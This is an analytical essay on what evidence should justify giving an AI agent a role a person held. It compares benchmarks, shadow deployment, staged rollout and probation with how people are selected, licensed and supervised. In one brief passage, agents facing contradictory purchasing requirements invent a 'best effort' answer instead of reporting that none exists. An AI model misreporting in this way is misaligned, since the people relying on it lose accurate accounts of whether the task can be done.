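# What evidence should justify handing an AI agent a role previously held by a person

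## The decision and the kinds of evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on real systems. For example, a system is an agent if it handles a refund request by looking up the order, deciding whether the company owes the customer money and sending the payment, but not if it only drafts a reply. Organisations now give agents work that people used to do, such as answering customers, renewing prescriptions, reading scans and running laboratory experiments.

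Each of these cases involves a handover, meaning the decision to let an agent carry out a role, or a defined part of it, in place of a person. Whoever makes that decision has to do so before knowing how the agent will perform in the job. How much evidence they should ask for depends on what the job involves and on who is harmed if they are wrong.

### What counts as an agent

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four conditions to select its 30 products instead of choosing among existing definitions. An agent must work with little oversight. It must pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change its environment rather than only converse, and it must handle loosely worded instructions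 across a range of related tasks. Requiring a range of tasks suits a catalogue of general-purpose products, but a system that only pays invoices can also replace a clerk, and its owner needs evidence just as much.

Most current agents have a large language model at their core. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that the model is only one part of what acts. The other parts are the "harness" (the software that supplies the model's memory, tools, permissions and approval steps), the environment in which it operates, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. A test score therefore applies to the whole configuration. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks drawn from the daily business of seven companies. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100 inside one commercial product, Claude Code, and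 53.45 inside another, Codex. The surrounding software accounted for the 11-point gap. If a company tests an agent and then gives it new tools or wider permissions, its test results come from a different configuration than the one it is now running.

### A role is more than its tasks

A task is a single piece of work with a beginning and an end. A role is a standing set of duties that belongs to one post, together with the exceptions, the authority to act and accountability for results. The job of a clerk who pays a company's suppliers shows the difference.

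O*NET OnLine, the US government's occupational database, classifies this clerk under *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, who "compute, classify, and record numerical data". Their listed tasks include issuing bills, preparing purchase orders and compiling reports on what the firm owes. A tester could write an exam for each task, and an agent could pass every exam without having shown that it can hold the post.

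Most of the clerk's day is routine work, comparing invoices with purchase orders and delivery records, entering them and scheduling payments. Exceptions are rarer and cost more. A supplier may send the same invoice twice under slightly different numbers, or an invoice may have the right amount in the wrong currency. Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, reports Trustmi's analysis of $240 billion in company payments, in which duplicates made up about half the value of the errors. Trustmi sells software that catches such errors, so its figures are a better guide to the kinds of mistake than to how common they are.

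A good clerk also knows when to ask, and will ring the buyer or the supplier before paying anyone if two documents contradict each other. Task lists tend to leave this skill out, and agents have been poor at a similar skill. When Lu and colleagues gave agents purchasing problems with contradictory requirements, most of the agents' responses offered an invented "best effort" solution instead of reporting that none existed. A test with only solvable problems would not have revealed this.

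Companies usually split the authority to spend, so that the employee who orders goods is not the one who approves the invoice or releases the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes how an agent with access to email, purchasing and payment systems can combine those separate controls under one identity. When that happens, replacing a clerk with the agent also removes the checks by colleagues that used to catch the clerk's mistakes.

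Finally, the clerk answers for mistakes. The US federal government is unusually strict about this. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Job Aid 2*, a training document, officers who certify payments must personally repay any improper one. The liability is automatic, and an officer can only petition for relief afterwards, for instance by showing that reasonable diligence would not have revealed the problem. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* also makes these officers responsible for the facts on the voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. *Veterans Affairs--Liability of Alexander Tripp*, a decision from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, confirms that officials who merely approve the spending carry no such liability. A private company's clerk seldom has to repay a mistake but can lose the job. An agent has no savings or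 career to lose, so a handover has to make somebody else answerable for its mistakes.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that whether an employer can hand over the routine part of a job and leave the rest with a person depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks. In their economic model, AI takes tasks out of a "weak bundle" and the human job shrinks. In a "strong bundle", the tasks stay together, so the person stays and AI improves the work. A Princeton summary of this research gives radiologists as an example of a strong bundle, since they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

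Good results on one part of a role may justify handing over that part if it separates cleanly from the rest. Otherwise, those results leave most of the role unexamined. Paying suppliers is probably an intermediate case, because matching invoices is easy to separate, but spotting the one that needs a phone call happens during the matching. The decision also has more than two possible outcomes. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, recommends that every proposed use end in one of four decisions: assist, pilot, automate or avoid.

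### Four kinds of evidence

Organisations can gather evidence for a handover in four main ways, which differ in how much real work the agent handles and how much it can affect real people.

A pre-deployment benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that the organisation runs before the agent does any real work. For the clerk's post, this might be several hundred old invoices whose correct treatment the accounts department already knows, with some duplicates and forgeries mixed in. The benchmark is easy to repeat, harms nobody, and lets several agents or people take the same test, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

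In a shadow deployment, the agent works on live cases in parallel with the person, and the organisation records the agent's outputs but does not use them. For example, a clerk and an agent might both process the same invoices, but the bank sends only the clerk's payments. This tests the agent on the real mix of work, including unusual cases that no test writer foresaw. It does not show the consequences of the agent's decisions, since suppliers cannot complain about payments they never receive.

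A staged rollout lets the agent act for real on a growing share or range of cases, with a condition to meet before each increase. The company might begin with small invoices from long-standing suppliers, then raise the limit, then admit new suppliers. Mistakes now cost money, though the limits cap the losses. Good performance at one stage may not predict performance at the next if the cases get harder.

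Probation is a fixed period in which the agent holds the actual role, under extra monitoring and with somebody still able to take the work back. The agent handles the month-end rush, disputes and unexpected phone calls as they come. In practice, being able to take the work back requires continuing to pay for a person or team that knows how to do it.

The earlier kinds of evidence are worth collecting because they reveal faults when fixing them costs less. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a checklist for organisations, says that fixing a failure in a realistic copy of the working environment costs orders of magnitude less than fixing it in live use. It also warns that well-tested agents still fail in live use under conditions their developers did not anticipate, so the later kinds of evidence are needed too. How many of the later kinds are needed should depend on the job. *The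 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for release criteria that match the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

An organisation can err by installing an unfit agent or by keeping a person in a role that the agent would do better. A test score alone is not enough to judge whether an agent is fit. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a procedure for qualifying agents for business use, which checks whether an agent reaches the required reliability with an acceptable amount of human oversight and at a tolerable cost. In the paper's trial on 750 clinical-audit cases, two agents working alone were within 0.3 percentage points of each other in accuracy but differed in their suitability for deployment.

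When a company installs an unfit agent, it loses some money, but much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppliers wait for payment, hospital patients suffer from the agent's errors, and a clerk loses a job to an agent that cannot do it. The remaining staff can be harmed too. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management and found that some deployments left workers responsible for outcomes after authority over those outcomes had moved to the AI.

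Keeping a person in a role that an agent would do better wastes the employer's money and time. It also harms people who get slower service or suffer from mistakes the agent would have avoided, such as a supplier whose invoice sits unprocessed or a patient who waits longer for a result. The person who keeps the job benefits, at least for a while. This error is much harder to notice than deploying a bad agent, which leads to duplicate payments and angry letters, because nobody complains about the work that an agent would have done if it had been deployed. Shadow deployment is useful partly because it records how the agent would have handled the same work, so the two can be compared.

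A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose that the agent is either unfit or better than the person, and that after looking at the evidence the organisation puts the probability that it is unfit at *p*. Let *L* be the loss from installing an unfit agent and *M* the loss from keeping the person when the agent is better. Installing has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *M*, which rearranges to

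*p* < *M* / (*L* + *M*).

If the loss from installing an unfit agent, *L*, is nine times the loss from missing a good one, the organisation should install the agent only when it puts the chance of unfitness below 10%. Confining the agent to small invoices and being able to remove it within a day would reduce *L*. If *L* fell to equal the other loss, the threshold would rise to 50%. A staged rollout can therefore start on weaker evidence than a full handover would need.

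The calculation adds up losses as though one party bore them all, and a better estimate of *p* would not fix this weakness. An employer that counts only its own money will set *L* too low whenever suppliers or patients bear most of the damage, and will then install agents too readily. It may set *M* too low for the same reason. Estimating *M* also requires knowing how well people do the job now, the human baseline, which many organisations have never measured.

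### How organisations decide now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of current practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had agents in production or in pilots with real users, and surveyed people who build agents. Of 306 valid survey responses, they kept the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use.

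Only 39% of the surveyed teams compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or people doing the work. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed, which can be a fair answer. For example, one interviewed team's agent took over human-resources work from a mix of staff, procedures and older software, so the team had no single earlier process to measure.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 75% evaluated their agents without a benchmark set (in this study, a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, monitoring in live use and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions. The other five teams built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams went without benchmark sets for several reasons. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling cases could take months of expert work.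 Some suppliers customised the agent so heavily for each client that no common test made sense. In insurance work, teams might learn only later that a decision was wrong, through a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

The practice is less reckless than these numbers suggest. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the teams that described their evaluation methods relied on people to check outputs, although only 31 teams answered that question. Most of these systems assisted someone who remained in the role, and an expert who reviews each output can make up for limited testing beforehand. If the organisation later removes the expert, the uneventful months don't prove that the agent can work alone, because they measured the agent and the expert together. A team that had logged every correction would have much better evidence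 of how the agent would perform alone.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and professional events, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed rates for the industry. Later surveys used somewhat different questions, and none gives a clear update to the 39% figure. LangChain, which sells agent-testing tools, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*, and 52.4% reported running tests on fixed sets. Of those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation at all. The higher testing rate may reflect a looser question and the large share of technology firms in the sample as much as any real difference in practice. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies from one startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026 and found much less testing. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, three had structured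 test sets with automated scoring, and 17 had low confidence that their latest update had improved the product.

The newest figures, from August 2026, appear in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), which reports a survey of 140 readers and panel members of the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among organisations that test before deployment, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its internal tests and then fail in front of customers within the previous year. The share of agent-using organisations that allowed some changes to live systems on automated test results alone, or were building towards it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Part of this change may be noise, because respondents in both months selected themselves and the August group included more people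 with final say over purchases. Among those purchasers alone, however, the first share also fell, from 88% to 61%.

A buyer that has not tested an agent cannot count on the developer to supply test results. Only four of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

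## How people are judged fit for a role

Employers and professions usually admit a person to a role in steps. They select among applicants, require an examination or licence for some jobs, let the newcomer practise under supervision, keep them on probation and then review their work periodically. An accounts clerk may face only an interview and a few months' probation, while a surgeon goes through all five steps. Researchers have measured how well several of these steps work, and their results are a useful comparison for the evidence organisations gather about agents.

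### Selection

A selection method is useful to the extent that it predicts how well people will do the job. Psychologists measure this with a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between scores on the method and job performance, often as rated by a supervisor. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If the coefficient is *r*, applicants who score one standard deviation above average should, as a group, perform *r* standard deviations above average.

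The coefficient also gives the odds of choosing correctly between two people. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two random applicants will turn out to be the better worker with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π.

A coefficient of 0.5 therefore picks the better applicant two times in three, where tossing a coin would do so one time in two.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods and supplied the standard figures for more than two decades. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three co-authors published lower estimates for most of the common methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new figures side by side. The last column below gives a low estimate for each method,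 and about one workplace in ten would fall below it.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Low estimate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
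| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Some of the changes come from newer data, but much of the revision concerns a correction for "range restriction". If an employer hires only the top scorers on a test, the people it hires will all have similar scores. Among them the test will seem to predict little, even if it would have separated good workers from bad ones across the whole pool of applicants. Researchers therefore scale the observed correlation up. Let *U* be the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired. The corrected correlation is

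*rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²),

so an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 if applicants' scores were one and a half times as spread out as those of the people hired.

This correction suits studies that test applicants and follow the ones who get the job. But about 80% of the studies behind the standard figures tested existing employees, whose employers had almost never used the test to hire them. Hiring had usually done little to narrow their scores, yet earlier analysts applied the large correction to these studies too. Some researchers dispute how far the estimates should fall. Oh, Le and Roth describe conditions in which range restriction matters even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only in extreme cases, such as when an employer hired at most one applicant in ten using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test.

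Even the best single method predicts job performance only modestly. At 0.42, a structured interview identifies the better of two applicants about 64% of the time, and an unstructured one, at 0.19, about 56%. Results also differ a lot between workplaces, so Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the figure for structured interviews as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". Employers can predict performance better by combining methods, and a weighted combination of six common ones reaches 0.61 on the new figures, compared with 0.66 on the old.

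The revision also moved job-specific methods to most of the top places and general mental ability down the list. An analysis of 113 studies from this century puts the coefficient for general mental ability lower still, at 0.23. For a clerk's job, this favours questions about invoices over puzzles. It also gives reason to doubt that high scores on general reasoning tests are strong evidence of an agent's fitness for a particular post, though the coefficients come only from studies of people.

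### Examinations and licences

An examination or licence sets a minimum that a candidate must meet before doing the work. The closest measure in the table is the job knowledge test, at 0.40, but employers use it to rank applicants rather than to pass or fail them.

Teachers' credentials can be compared more directly with the work they are supposed to guarantee. *Identifying Effective Teachers Using Performance on the Job* (Gordon, Kane and Staiger, 2006) used mathematics results from Los Angeles primary schools between 2000 and 2003, covering roughly 150,000 pupils a year, to estimate how much each teacher's pupils gained, allowing for the pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. Pupils' gains did not differ significantly between teachers who held a state certificate when hired and those who did not. Within each group, however, the gap between an average teacher and one at the 75th percentile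 was about five times as large as the gap between the groups.

Teachers' performance on the job was much more informative. The researchers ranked new teachers by their pupils' gains over the teachers' first two years, then looked at the third year. Pupils of top-quarter teachers gained 5 percentile points relative to comparable pupils, while pupils of bottom-quarter teachers lost 5. For comparison, an experiment in Tennessee that cut class sizes from about 22 to 16 raised results by about 5 points, at a far higher cost.

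Gordon and colleagues concluded that states should let more uncertified people start teaching and schools should be much more reluctant to give tenure to teachers who do badly in their first two years. Kane made the same case in Harvard Magazine's *Grading Teachers* (2006), asking why schools are not selective "at the point where we actually have some information".

Examinations may still be useful despite these results. A school had already chosen to hire every teacher in the comparison, so the study cannot show how people would do without any screening. The proposal still requires a degree and proof of subject knowledge, because teachers' test scores are modestly related to their results. The outcome is also narrow, since a teacher can be good at things that a mathematics test does not measure. Gathering evidence on the job also harms some pupils in a way that an examination does not, because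 those taught by a new teacher in the bottom quarter fall behind while the school is finding out how good the teacher is.

### Supervised practice

Medicine deals with this problem by letting trainees treat patients under supervision and reducing the supervision gradually. Many programmes now decide how much supervision a trainee still needs by dividing the work into "entrustable professional activities", such as managing patients with cataract. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced the idea in 2005. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) defines one as a unit of practice that a supervisor can fully entrust to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. The trainee's work must contribute to care without needing to be checked again, so an exercise that a senior doctor always reviews before anyone acts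 on it does not count.

For each activity, the programme gives the trainee one of five levels of supervision:

1. The trainee may watch but not act.
2. The trainee acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee acts with no supervisor in the room, but one is quickly available.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees.

The same person can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another. A full description of an activity also lists what the activity excludes, what could go wrong, what evidence a decision requires and how soon the permission should expire if the doctor stops practising.

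The evidence that a trainee is fit for a role comes mainly from the workplace. Supervisors watch the trainee, talk through cases and review records and letters. Written tests and simulations can contribute, but ten Cate and Taylor say these cannot replace observation of real work. Supervisors also judge whether the trainee is reliable and honest and knows their own limits. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking, "What will you do when you don't know what to do?"

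It is hard to say how many observations are enough. At the medical school in Utrecht, students need two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory observations for most of the smaller activities. For colonoscopy, trainees customarily needed 140 supervised procedures before working independently. But in a study that ten Cate and Taylor cite, it took 500 procedures each before every trainee succeeded 90% of the time. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore treat such numbers as guidelines and leave the decision to experienced judges. They also expect a doctor who moves from a general hospital to one with much more complex patients to need closer supervision again for a while.

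The scheme suits handovers because it grants trust for one activity at a time, in a given setting and at a stated level of supervision. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues propose using it for AI tools in medical education, such as software that screens applications to medical school. They would judge a tool on its ability, integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (agreement with ethical principles), and they suggest an entrustment scale made for AI. Their proposal does not include a trial to show whether people who use the scale make better decisions.

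Checks continue after training. A hospital gives each doctor "privileges", which are permissions to provide particular kinds of care there. The Joint Commission, an American hospital accreditor, calls for a period of monitoring whenever a doctor receives a new privilege. Its guidance, *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, last reviewed in 2022, applies this requirement even to experienced doctors, highly regarded specialists and existing staff who add a new procedure.

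In practice, the monitoring of new doctors can be light. Stony Brook University Hospital's *Important Information Regarding Your Clinical Privileges*, a policy revised in 2025, requires a new doctor to have three cases reviewed within six months of starting clinical work. A colleague can approve the plan beforehand, watch the procedure or read the file afterwards. Doctors who don't submit the reviews lose their privileges after a further month. Doctors who trained at the hospital within the past year are exempt if their programme director vouches for them.

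Three cases can reveal only gross incompetence. A doctor who makes a serious mistake in one case out of ten has a 73% chance of making none in three randomly chosen cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The cases may not be random either, because the doctor under review is responsible for supplying them.

### Probation and periodic review

During probation, the newcomer holds the post but the employer can still dismiss them easily. The employer sees how the person handles the whole job over weeks or months, which no interview or examination can show. However, people know they are on probation, which affects how they behave.

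*The effect of employment protection on worker effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) studied 545 men and 313 women hired for white-collar jobs at a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. For the first 12 weeks, the bank could dismiss them at will. After that, Italian law gave them some of the strongest protection against dismissal in the developed world. The researchers recorded each person's days of sick leave every week for a year.

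*Absenteeism and Employment Protection*, by the same researchers, reports that sick leave took up 0.68% of working time during probation and 1.50% afterwards, equivalent to about 1.6 and 3.6 days in a 240-day working year. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for month of hiring, branch characteristics, and the worker's age, sex and education. Absence also jumped when protection began. It should have risen gradually if new staff had simply been learning how much absence their colleagues tolerated.

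The study measures attendance, not the quality of anyone's work. The higher absence rate is not necessarily worse, because some workers on probation may have come to the office when they should have stayed home sick. Still, an employer that used the first 12 weeks to predict absences for the rest of the year would have been wrong by a factor of two.

Personnel psychologists also distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest, and typical performance, which is what they do in ordinary work over time. Sackett and colleagues give the example of soldiers who repaired a radio while an observer with a checklist watched every step. Most of them probably did their best for that short time. An examination also measures something close to maximum performance, and probation measures something between maximum and typical performance.

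Periodic review is supposed to catch people who were fit for the role but no longer are. Skills fade without practice, and ten Cate and Taylor report that directors of surgical training see a marked decline in the skills of trainees who return from one to three years of research. But organisations often neglect these reviews. Hospitals must continuously collect and use data on their doctors' work, and a presentation by the Joint Commission (2026) lists three parts of that duty among the medical-staff standards that its inspectors flagged most often in 2025. In American schools, according to Gordon and colleagues, districts usually gave tenure after two or three years as a matter of course.

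### What these methods assume about people

A hospital can accept three reviewed cases as evidence because it already knows a great deal about people who have finished medical school, practised elsewhere and want to keep their licence. The same evidence would prove very little about a complete stranger. All the methods above depend on similar background knowledge, most of which nobody writes down because it is true of almost every applicant. At least four of these assumptions need checking before anyone applies the same methods to an agent.

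Examiners assume that a person who passes an exam also has the ordinary skills it leaves out. A bookkeeping test does not check whether the candidate can remember a phone call from that morning or will notice that two documents contradict each other. Almost anyone who can pass the test can do these things, so checking for them would waste time.

This assumption fails for agents. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* points out that a model may pass examination questions and still fail when it has to deal with local protocols, incomplete information or a patient's ambiguous account of their illness. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the agents that invented an answer to contradictory purchasing requirements showed a similar gap. The figure of 0.40 for job knowledge tests does not apply to agents either, because it describes how knowledge relates to performance among human workers,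 who mostly acquired their knowledge along with years of other experience. An agent can have the knowledge without the ordinary skills that come with such experience, so an organisation has to test those skills directly.

A licence that lasts for years also relies on its holder staying much the same. People usually change slowly enough for periodic review to have a chance of detecting the change. An agent stays the same only while the organisation keeps its whole configuration fixed. A fixed agent may be steadier than a person, since its skills do not fade from lack of practice, but a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight. *From Agents to Governance*, a paper on the skills doctors need for working with AI, includes among them an understanding of how developers monitor and update a model over its life. An organisation could treat each substantial update as a new appointment and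 repeat the relevant checks, as the hospital rule for new privileges suggests.

Organisations that have one employee check another's work assume that the two will not usually make the same mistake. This is only partly true of people, because colleagues who trained together can share a misconception. The assumption is much less safe for copies of one model, which may all misread an invoice in the same way, so having a second copy check the first adds little.

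Finally, people fear losing their job or their licence. In the Italian study, the same workers took twice as much sick leave once the bank could no longer easily dismiss them, which suggests how strongly this fear can affect behaviour. An employer cannot count on the threat of removal to make an agent careful. An agent also has no such reason to slacken when a trial period ends, although probation for agents has other weaknesses.

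Instead, people who no longer do the work can be the ones who fear the consequences, as in some of the deployments Lee studied. Participants in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, another interview study, saw the same risk for clinical staff. Under proposals to license AI systems themselves, the penalty would have to fall on a company or a person to deter anyone.

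### The reply that human assessment is weak too

Someone who favours a handover can reply that these demands for evidence are excessive. Employers hire people based on interviews that predict performance barely better than chance, and hospitals let doctors work alone after three reviewed cases. If nobody can prove that a human clerk will perform well, it seems unfair to require that proof before giving an agent the job.

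The evidence on human assessment gives this reply a good deal of support. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* estimated the share of doctors finishing paediatric training who were ready to practise unsupervised in each of 17 activities. The share was 98% for newborn care, 77% for resuscitating and stabilising patients, and 53% for behavioural and mental health. An organisation that demanded proof of competence in every part of the role would have to turn away many newly trained doctors. If it demanded this proof only of agents, it would sometimes keep a person in a role that an agent would do better.

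An organisation can expect the same performance from a person and an agent in the same role, but how much evidence it needs before believing that either will perform that well depends on what it already knows about them. A new doctor whose test results show a weakness in mental health care has usually met enough patients to recognise a difficult case, can refer it to a colleague and has strong reasons to do so. The organisation can't assume this of an agent with the same results, so those results justify less confidence in the agent. To be equally confident in both, it has to collect more evidence about the agent.

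Gathering more evidence is often cheaper for an agent than for a person. No hospital could ask a surgeon to repeat the same 500 operations under slightly different conditions, but a company can run an agent through thousands of old invoices, change one detail in each and run them all again. The main expense is establishing the correct answers, which may still require an experienced clerk to go through the invoices. Assessments of people are weak partly because employers choose weak methods. An employer that relies on unstructured interviews could switch to structured ones, and would then have a better idea of how good its staff are before comparing an agent with them.

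## How good the agent has to be

An employer that has measured its staff still has to choose whose performance the agent must match. Suppose a company is replacing a clerk who processes supplier invoices. The departing clerk gets 92% of them right, the average clerk in the department gets 94%, and the most careful clerks get 97%. A clerk using software that flags suspicious invoices gets 98%. An agent that gets 95% right would do better than the departing clerk and the average clerk, but worse than the most careful clerks or a clerk using the software.

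### Four possible comparisons

Comparing the agent with the person it replaces measures the handover's direct effect on suppliers, but it makes the standard depend on who is leaving. An employer that had hired a weak clerk could justify a bad agent, even though the same agent would be unfit to replace a strong clerk in the same job.

The average holder of the role is a steadier comparison, and it suits an agent that will replace many people at once. However, that average includes people who are tired, distracted or poorly trained.

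Employers and courts expect an individual to perform more like a careful and competent holder of the role than a typical one. A clerk who pays the same invoice twice can't excuse the mistake by saying that other clerks make it too. This standard is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide who counts as careful and competent before measuring their performance.

The last comparison is with the best available arrangement of person and machine. If a clerk using the flagging software gets 98% right, using the 95% agent instead adds 300 mistakes a month. The company might still save money, but it should compare the agent with the best arrangement it could have, which may be better than its current one. An arrangement is available only if the organisation can staff and pay for it. If a hospital cannot recruit anyone to read its scans at night, the alternative to the agent is reading them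 in the morning.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain has written one of these comparisons into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging safety. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the benchmark the law already uses to assess human drivers.

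The government put the current draft principles out for consultation in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). They set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The draft standard is already above that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless.

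The Law Commissions, the public bodies that reviewed the law on self-driving vehicles, considered three safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to them agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

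The draft describes the standard through ten principles of behaviour, which include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The department considered setting a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. In the near future, British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and police records are incomplete. The biggest problem is that the minister has to decide before the vehicles are on the road, and collision figures will be available only afterwards. Employers will have similar problems in any role where serious mistakes are uncommon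 or slow to appear.

Using behaviour avoids the wait, but the department is assuming that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. It can check this only afterwards, through yearly monitoring. ITS UK, a transport-technology industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. This is reasonable, because a developer can't tell from the principles how many late reactions to a hazard would be too many.

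### Any improvement, or a margin

The argument for accepting any improvement over people is that mistakes an agent could prevent continue while a company waits for a better one. Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a month, and its clerks get 94% of them right on average while the agent gets 95% right. The agent would prevent 100 mistakes a month. If the company waits a year for an agent that gets 97% right, it allows 1,200 mistakes that the first agent would have prevented. It could instead install the first agent now and replace it when the better one arrives.

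The Department for Transport argues similarly against a standard above "careful and competent". It expects a higher standard to slow down authorisation and so delay the safety benefits. Industry respondents added that nobody has defined such a standard or knows how to measure it. One respondent worried that very cautious vehicles would make the people around them drive more aggressively.

Those who want an agent to outscore people by a margin can argue that a measured improvement may not be real. A company that tries ten agents and picks the top scorer will tend to pick one whose score was helped by luck, and the job may include cases that the test left out. If an agent only has to match the human score, some that pass will be worse than people at the job.

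Stronger evidence, rather than a better agent, would answer part of this objection. The company can keep the bar at the human level and require enough test cases to rule out luck. But more cases of the same kind won't show how the agent handles cases the test omitted, so some margin above the human level is still reasonable when the test differs much from the job.

A margin also makes sense when the handover is hard to reverse. The plan to install the agent now and upgrade it later depends on the company being able to take the work back if the agent performs poorly. If the clerks have left and nobody remembers how the suppliers' accounts work, a one-point improvement hardly makes up for losing that option. Keeping some of the clerks would weaken this argument, but the company would have to pay their salaries.

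An average improvement can still leave some people worse off. An agent might make fewer mistakes overall but more of them on invoices from small suppliers with unusual paperwork. Requiring it to beat the clerks by five points overall would not rule this out, so a separate standard for each group is better. The British draft includes a partial version of this, that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Errors can also differ in severity even when their rates are equal, so an organisation has to examine severity separately.

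Finally, the public may insist that automated vehicles be safer than a careful and competent driver. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which the department cites, found that raising safety above that level could significantly increase support for them. Support matters because a safer service prevents accidents only if people use it. But some people may demand more because they misunderstand the standard. In the department's workshops, people accepted "careful and competent" more readily once they understood that it was higher than average.

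Requiring the agent to outperform the person by a margin is easiest to justify when the handover is hard to undo or the test only loosely resembles the job. When a company can remove the agent within a day and has tested it on a large sample of real work, requiring much more than some improvement mostly prolongs mistakes the agent would have prevented.

### Measuring the human baseline

All of these standards depend on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of the people who do the role, under the same conditions and scoring as the agent. For the clerks, the company would give several of them and the agent the same random sample of invoices. The clerks should have their usual tools and amount of time. Someone who does not know which answers came from the agent should score them all.

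Shortcuts in measuring the human baseline can bias it in either direction. Clerks who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual, which raises the baseline. Past records avoid this problem, but they contain only the mistakes somebody noticed, so they make people look better than they are. Testing a single clerk mostly shows how well that clerk performs, rather than how well clerks perform in general.

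The choice of reference standard, meaning the answers counted as correct, can predetermine the result of the comparison. If the company scores the agent and the clerks against the clerks' own past decisions, the clerks get 100% by definition, and the agent loses a mark whenever it disagrees with them, even if it is right. The correct answers have to come from an expert who had no part in the original decisions. Preferably, a second expert also judges the same cases, to show how often such experts disagree.

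The people in the baseline must also do comparable work. The British draft requires data on human drivers to come from comparable locations and circumstances, and to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the rules. Most of the existing evidence does not meet these requirements. The draft cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, showing 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers.

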